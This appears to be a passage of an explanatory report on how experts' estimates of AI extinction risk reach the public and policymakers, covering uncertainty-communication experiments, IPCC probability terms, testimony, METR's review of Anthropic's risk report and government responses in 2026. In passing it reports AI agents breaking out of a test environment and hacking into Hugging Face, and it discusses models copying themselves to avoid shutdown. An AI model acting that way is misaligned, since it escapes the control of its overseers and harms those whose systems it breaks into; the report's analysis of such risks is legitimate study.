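All four groups had similar opinions beforehand. The simplest explanation is that the talk was new to some people and familiar to others. Similarly, the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration already knew the main arguments and hardly changed their views in eight weeks. The result for the experts is tentative because it comes from only two people.

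The study had no control group, but that matters less than it would for polls taken years apart, because little else could have changed people's minds in the hour or so between the two surveys. A more serious doubt is whether the answers reflect what people came to believe. Someone who has just listened to a speaker argue that AI will kill everyone may feel some pressure to agree, even in an anonymous survey. Soares, whose arguments the study tested, also helped write the paper.

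Another 40 people took only the first survey, and some may have left because the talk did not convince them. If none of those 40 changed their minds, the average rise among everyone who took the first survey would be 4.4 points instead of 6.4.

The audience was also unusual, and its makeup affected the level of agreement far more than Soares's talk did. Kestin and Soares asked attendees whether they agreed with the Center for AI Safety's 22-word statement on extinction risk. Agreement rose from 93% before the talk to 96% after it. In earlier surveys, 70% of US voters and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates had agreed with the same statement.

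An audience that heard both sides became slightly less convinced of the threat. At the Munk Debate in Toronto in June 2023, Bengio and Max Tegmark argued that AI research and development poses an existential threat, and LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued that it does not. The share of the audience that agreed with the motion fell from 67% before the debate to 64% afterwards.

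LeCun and Mitchell won under the rules because their side gained votes, but almost two-thirds of the audience still disagreed with them. A net change of three points could mean that hardly anyone changed their mind, or that 20% switched one way and 17% the other. The vote would also have missed anyone who went from thinking the threat very large to thinking it small but real. The two events together suggest that a warning's effect depends on whether a skilled opponent answers it, but this is only a guess because the audiences, questions and years were all different.

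### How long the effects last

The Harvard audience answered the second survey on the same evening, and Hoes and Gilardi measured concern in the same survey in which people saw the headlines. Neither study measured what participants believed a month later. If a six-point rise halved every month, less than one point would remain after three months. Repeated warnings might keep concern high, or people might get used to them.

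The polls contain some hints that public concern faded. In YouGov's first survey after the pause letter, 69% supported a pause. Later in April, 61% of people who read the same wording did. Some of the enthusiasm may have worn off, but the first survey also asked whether AI would overtake human intelligence just before it asked about a pause, which may have raised support. Concern about extinction also fell, from 46% in April 2023 to 36% at the end of 2024. People may have lost interest, or they may have started using AI and found it less frightening than they expected.

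An April 2023 finding counts against that second explanation. Among people who used AI tools somewhat or very often, 63% were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. Young people use AI more and worry more about extinction in general, which may account for part of the gap. To separate these explanations, pollsters would have to follow the same people over time, recording when they started using AI and which warnings they had heard.

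## How should uncertain expert views be given to policymakers?

Policymakers hear from experts directly, in hearings and written reports, as well as through headlines. Hiding the uncertainty in expert estimates may mislead them, but stressing it may give them a reason to do nothing. Psychologists have studied this problem for official statistics and climate change, where estimates are much less uncertain than they are for AI.

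### Does admitting uncertainty reduce trust?

Many scientists fear that people will trust them less if they admit how unsure they are. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth on the BBC News website with 1,531 (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020).

In the first experiment, people read a short text about unemployment in the UK, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only a figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000) or a statement that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". The table gives their average ratings of uncertainty and trust, with higher numbers meaning more of each.

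| What people read | How uncertain the figure seemed | Trust in the figure | Trust in the writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The figure alone | 4.14 | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| The figure and a range | 4.78 | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| The figure and a verbal warning | 5.82 | 3.51 | 4.19 |

Across the four online experiments, the range slightly lowered trust in the figure, and the verbal warning lowered it more than three times as much. Neither had much effect on trust in the source. One experiment used migration statistics, a divisive subject in the UK, and people's opinions of migration did not change how they reacted to the uncertainty. On the BBC website, readers noticed a range around the unemployment rate but trusted the figure just as much. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) found much the same with 10,519 people and COVID-19 statistics in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on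 public trust*.

These averages hide some disagreement. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reports that 25% to 49% of participants in a group of earlier studies took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% took it as the opposite.

In the third experiment, giving a range around a central figure did not noticeably reduce trust, but giving only a range, "between 17,000 and 215,000", did. Hinton's "10 to 20%" also has no central figure. Adding the word "estimated" did not make people see a number as less certain, so readers of a headline about "an estimated 10% chance" of extinction would probably not realize that the 10% is a guess.

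All of these experiments were about facts that could be measured, at least in principle. Statisticians know roughly how far off an unemployment survey can be, but nobody knows how far off Hinton's estimate could be. Trying to maximize trust would also be a mistake. People who trust a gut estimate of extinction as much as an unemployment statistic have misunderstood it, so a verbal warning that lowers their trust helps them.

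### How readers misinterpret "likely"

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for the world's governments, expresses probabilities with a fixed set of terms. For example, "very likely" means above 90% and "unlikely" means below 33%. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) asked 223 volunteers to read 13 sentences from an IPCC report, four of them slightly altered, and say what probability the scientists had in mind. Some volunteers saw only the terms, some also saw the official range next to each term, and others saw a narrower range within the official one.

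| Term | IPCC meaning | Median interpretation, words only | Median interpretation, words and numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 33% | 17% |

About half of the words-only group could open a table of the official meanings at any time, but this helped only a little. A quarter of the volunteers thought "very likely" meant less than 70%. Printing numbers in the sentences cut the share of answers outside the official range from 53% to 41%.

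Budescu later repeated the study with over 11,000 people in 24 countries. Fordham University, where he works, reports that most people took "very likely" to mean around 70%, and that adding numbers helped in every country. Even then, only 40% gave percentages that matched the official definitions, according to Verma, Howgego and Padma. Budescu suspected that some people's opinions about the climate had influenced their answers.

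In all these studies, people's answers were too close to 50%. This makes climate change seem less certain than scientists believe, because many of the IPCC's main findings have high probabilities. It would probably make extinction from AI seem more likely than experts believe, because most of their estimates are low. An expert who believes the risk is 3% could correctly call extinction "very unlikely", and readers might think she meant 33%. The real error might be smaller, because some of the "unlikely" sentences in the 2009 study contained confusing double negatives.

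The IPCC's terms are also too coarse for small risks. Hinton's 10 to 20% counts as "unlikely", as do the 3% from AI experts and 0.38% from superforecasters in the 2022 tournament. The lowest term, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything below 1%, including both 0.38% and one in 15 million. It is safer to give the number when reporting AI risks.

Budescu and colleagues recommended defining the event precisely, explaining where the uncertainty comes from, and using words and numbers together, with wider ranges where the evidence is weaker. In advice to the IPCC, Budescu (2016) suggested that "likely" could come with a range as narrow as 65% to 75% if the data justified it.

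Defining the event is at least as important for AI. Semafor describes an MIT survey in which 272 experts gave 18 of 24 types of AI risk a more than 10% chance of causing a "catastrophic" outcome before 2030. A catastrophe could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or "civilization-scale" harm. A minister who isn't given this definition might think of extinction, when some of the experts were thinking of an expensive cyberattack.

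The IPCC's ranges are harder to copy. Even though climate scientists can test their models against measurements, Dethier (2023) argues in *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports* that the panel's likelihoods have no single statistical meaning. In his view, they only express how well the evidence fits a hypothesis according to some method. No such method exists for extinction from AI, so an official-looking range could make guesses look as well supported as climate findings.

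Anyone who gives policymakers a range for AI risk should therefore explain what it represents. Hinton's 10 to 20% reflects one person's uncertainty, whereas the spread of answers in the tournament reflects disagreement between people. No statistical theory implies that the true risk lies within that spread.

### Testimony

On 25 July 2023, Bengio, Russell and Amodei testified before a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee. Amodei warned that within two to three years, AI might enable many more people to carry out large-scale biological attacks. This was more useful to senators than a p(doom) because he named a specific danger and a timeframe, so they could ask biologists about it at the time and check it later. By the end of 2025, OpenAI had raised its rating of the danger that its models could help people make biological weapons. This is evidence that Amodei was worried about a real trend, but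 it does not prove him right, since the rating is a company's assessment of the danger and not a record of actual attacks.

*Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm* (Curi, 2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders invited senators from both parties to a private, one-hour briefing on the "extraordinary dangers" of AI, planned for 16 September 2026. His letter pointed to Jacob Coxon's resignation post. The planned speakers were Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had helped investigate how OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face.

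In private, senators can ask basic questions without embarrassment and experts can be blunter about companies, but nobody else can check what the experts said. Sanders had held a public event in April, when US and Chinese researchers spoke for about 75 minutes in a livestream from the Capitol, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists* (2026). The Senate of Canada (2026) published a transcript of the committee meeting at which Hinton testified that February, so critics could look up his exact words.

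The choice of speakers affects what senators learn. Hinton and Tegmark both think AI could cause extinction, and the announced list included no sceptic such as LeCun. Cotra, by contrast, could describe a break-in that had already happened. Senators can believe her account without accepting anyone's estimate of extinction risk, so a good briefing would present the two separately. Organisers could also invite someone who disagrees, and ask every speaker to write down beforehand how likely they think a specific outcome is by a specific date.

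### The International AI Safety Report

Governments can also consult the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which is loosely modelled on the IPCC's reports. It reviews evidence and does not recommend policies. Bengio chaired the report, and more than 100 experts worked on it. A panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations advised the writers, who had the final say. Governments have more influence over the IPCC's reports, whose summaries they approve line by line.

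Bengio and his colleagues describe the disagreement over loss of control without trying to settle it. They say some experts find such scenarios implausible, while others think them likely enough to deserve attention because the harm would be so severe. They also concluded that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control, as Axios notes. The report came out in February, before the summer's break-ins, but those do not refute that conclusion, because an AI that escapes from a test environment is still a long way from escaping human control for good.

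The report gives no overall probability of catastrophe, and one would have been hard to agree on. The experts would first have needed to agree on a definition of catastrophe and a deadline, and then on a method of averaging their estimates, and the choice of method can change the result severalfold. Readers would probably have quoted that one number and ignored the rest of the report.

But without probabilities, an official who reads that experts disagree cannot tell whether the disagreement is between 0.01% and 0.1%, which might not affect any policy, or between 1% and 50%. The writers could avoid a misleading average by printing every contributor's estimate anonymously, next to a precise question. The Forecasting Research Institute comes close to this with its LEAP panel, whose medians it published with the outcome, the deadline and the assumed speed of AI progress.

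### When a company calls a risk "low"

AI companies also publish their own assessments. In its risk report, Anthropic judged that as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. In *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

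Why a risk is low can matter more to a regulator than the rating itself. If good safeguards keep the risk down, it may stay low when the next model comes out. But if the risk is low because models are too weak to cause a catastrophe, it will rise as they improve, and companies are trying to improve them as fast as they can. METR's explanation therefore implies that the assessment should be repeated for every major model.

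METR also called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Suppose a company's methods give a "low" result 95% of the time when the risk is low, but also 60% of the time when it is high. For a regulator who initially thought low and high risk equally likely, a "low" result should shift the odds to 0.95 to 0.6, or about 1.6 to 1, in favor of low risk. These percentages are invented, but they show why a "low" result from a weak test should reassure people only slightly.

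METR saw examples that Anthropic did not publish, and they led it to think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have guessed. Governments that rely on company reports will need someone with access to the unpublished evidence.

"Low" is as vague as "unlikely". A nuclear regulator might use it to mean a one-in-a-million chance per year, while someone who thinks later models have a 10% chance of killing everyone might call 1% low. A company that cannot justify a precise number could at least give an upper limit, such as "below 1% over the next year", and explain what would change its mind.

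### When does the exact probability matter?

For some decisions, a very rough estimate is enough. Suppose a government is considering a measure that would remove a tenth of the risk of extinction from AI, and that costs 0.1% of the loss at stake. If the probability of extinction is *p*, the measure prevents an expected loss of 0.1 × *p*. It is worth the cost if

0.1 × *p* > 0.001, or *p* > 1%.

| Estimated risk | Expected loss prevented | Cost | Worth doing? |
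|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% (tournament superforecasters) | 0.038% | 0.1% | No |
| 3% (tournament AI experts) | 0.3% | 0.1% | Yes |
| 10% (low end of Hinton's range) | 1% | 0.1% | Yes |

Hinton and the median AI expert would agree about the measure despite their different estimates of the risk. The government needs to know only whether the risk is above 1%, so it would waste time trying to find out whose estimate is right. Hinton was much more confident that the risk is above 1% than he was in his estimate of 10 to 20%.

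The government can decide without working out whether the median expert or the median superforecaster is right, even though they give opposite advice. If it gives each estimate equal weight, the average is 1.69%, which is enough to justify the measure. It should go ahead as long as it thinks there is at least a 24% chance that the experts' number is the better one, because 0.24 × 3% + 0.76 × 0.38% is just over 1%.

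The threshold depends just as much on how effective the measure is. If it removed half of the risk, it would be worthwhile at any risk above 0.2%, which includes the superforecasters' estimate too. If it removed only a hundredth, the risk would have to exceed 10%. Studying how well a policy works may therefore help a government more than another survey about extinction.

The burden a measure imposes matters in the same way. If the loss is the deaths of eight billion people, the measure in the example imposes an enormous burden, because 0.1% of that loss is equivalent to eight million deaths. A measure with a burden equivalent to 80,000 deaths would be worthwhile at any risk above 0.01%. People who disagree about whether to stop AI development could still agree on many policies that impose smaller burdens.

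### What the calculation leaves out

The example assumes the measure can only help, but a pause in one country might give the lead to a less careful developer elsewhere. If there is a one in three chance the measure raises the risk by a tenth instead of lowering it, the expected reduction falls from 10% to 3.3% and the threshold rises to 3%, which would leave the median AI expert undecided.

It also counts only people alive today. A government that considers extinction ten times worse because it would prevent future generations from existing should lower the threshold from 1% to 0.1%, which makes the measure worthwhile even on superforecasters' estimates. But with enough future people, the same reasoning would justify almost any sacrifice to prevent a one-in-a-billion risk, which many people see as a reason to distrust the method.

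Timing and fairness are missing as well. A government that waits a year may learn more about the risk, but it may also lose its chance to act. If it acts, patients could have to wait longer for new medicines, while the people who gain most may not have been born yet. Two governments that accept all the numbers could still disagree about whether it is right to make those patients wait.

### Precautionary and sceptical alternatives

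Under a precautionary approach, people who want to build a technology that could plausibly do irreversible harm have to show that it is safe, as Russell proposes. The government then does not have to choose between risk estimates of 0.38% and 3%, but it still has to decide what evidence would show that the risk is low enough. Developers may have no way to provide that evidence for superintelligence.

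Precaution can also be a reason not to delay AI. If AI would cure diseases, a long delay is dangerous too, and a rule against every plausible disaster would forbid both building AI and delaying it. Supporters of precaution can reply that humanity could recover from a delay but not from extinction. That is a good argument for treating the dangers differently, though some people would still die waiting for a cure.

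Sceptics such as Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not rely on these probabilities at all, so they would not put any of the three numbers into the formula. A government that agrees can still prepare for AI misuse by protecting hospitals from hackers and improving its defences against pandemics. These policies are useful even if superintelligence never arrives. They would probably do little to stop a superintelligence that had already escaped human control, so someone who expects one soon will not think they are enough.

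Governments could also agree in advance on what to do if AI gains a dangerous ability. For example, they could require companies to stop releasing a model if independent testers find that it can copy itself and avoid shutdown. A sceptic like those in the 2023 adversarial collaboration can readily accept such a rule because he does not expect it to apply. But if it does apply, he may regret accepting it, since the finding would hardly change his estimate of the risk.

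### What governments did in late 2026

The US government had begun intervening before Coxon resigned. On 12 June, it suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The LEAP panel had just estimated a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict an AI system's first public release on safety grounds by 2030. The June order did not count as such a restriction, because Anthropic had already released the models.

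In late July, after OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment, President Trump said "We're looking at controls". Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Reveals If He's Looking at AI Controls*, reports that Trump also worried about falling behind China. According to Sen. Mark Warner's office (2026), five Democratic senators complained a few days later that the administration's oversight was unpredictable and its standards for judging a model's danger were opaque. Without published standards, experts cannot know which evidence would be relevant to the government's decision.

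Trump sounded very different after the September warnings. On 14 September he called himself "the Hoax Buster" and called the idea of AI destroying the world a hoax. RTL Today's *I am the hoax buster* (2026) reports that he also compared the idea to warnings about climate change. He attacked Amodei for wanting to slow down, and said that the only guardrails needed were a smart president and the country itself, according to Geo News' *Trump rejects AI guardrails, calls fears of humanity's imminent extinction 'hoax'* (2026). He gave no probability, but his objection to losing the race with China does not depend on one, since someone who believed the risk was 3% could share it.

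Congress did not agree on a response. On 10 September, senators from both parties seemed about a week away from introducing an AI safety bill (Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*). *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reported that OpenAI was the most supportive of the talks, while Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups feared the result would let companies police themselves. By 29 September the talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had meanwhile proposed banning superintelligence and creating a federal agency for advanced AI (PBS News, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*).

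On the day Semafor reported the stalled talks, AI executives met Trump at the White House and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. House Speaker Mike Johnson promised "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that six companies later agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December.

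A president who called the danger a hoax supported safety audits two weeks later. These positions can be compatible, because audits cost little compared with a pause and so can be worthwhile even if the risk is tiny. They may also catch ordinary faults. Companies had their own reasons to take part. According to PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), experts told the Associated Press that the two companies seemed to be using their warnings partly to set the terms of their own safety rules.

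The accord's name could confuse people. According to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), an executive order signed the same day directed federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" for all AI. Most researchers use the word much more narrowly. A scientist who tells a US official that "superintelligence" could cause extinction may now seem to be talking about chatbots.

British and Chinese officials expressed more concern. In a speech on 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, and called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He planned to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek an agreement covering human oversight and independent checks, among other things. Like the International AI Safety Report, this approach does not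 require countries to agree on a probability.

The same month, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), an essay in the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal Qiushi, warned that advanced models were already showing signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The essay is not law, however, and China may have other reasons to want international rules, such as slowing American companies down.

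None of this shows that the scientists' warnings caused these decisions. The break-ins gave governments a separate reason to act, and the US had midterm elections in November. Trump talked about controls before Coxon resigned and rejected them afterwards, the opposite of what one would expect if the warnings had persuaded him. To find out what influenced each government, researchers would need to interview officials or compare drafts from before and after the warnings.

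### Rewriting a headline

Consider the headline "AI has a 10 to 20% chance of wiping out humanity". It gives an outcome but no deadline, and a reader could easily think that scientists had calculated the risk. Replacing the number with "AI is unlikely to wipe out humanity" would be worse, since readers interpret "unlikely" so differently. A better version would keep Hinton's number and make clear that it is his:

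In December 2024, the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton gave a gut estimate of a 10 to 20% chance that AI causes human extinction within 30 years, but other experts disagree widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%. A quarter of the AI experts said 0.25% or less, and a quarter said 12% or more. The median superforecaster, chosen for accurate short-range forecasts, said 0.38%. All these numbers are personal judgements, because nobody has past cases or a tested model from which to calculate the risk.
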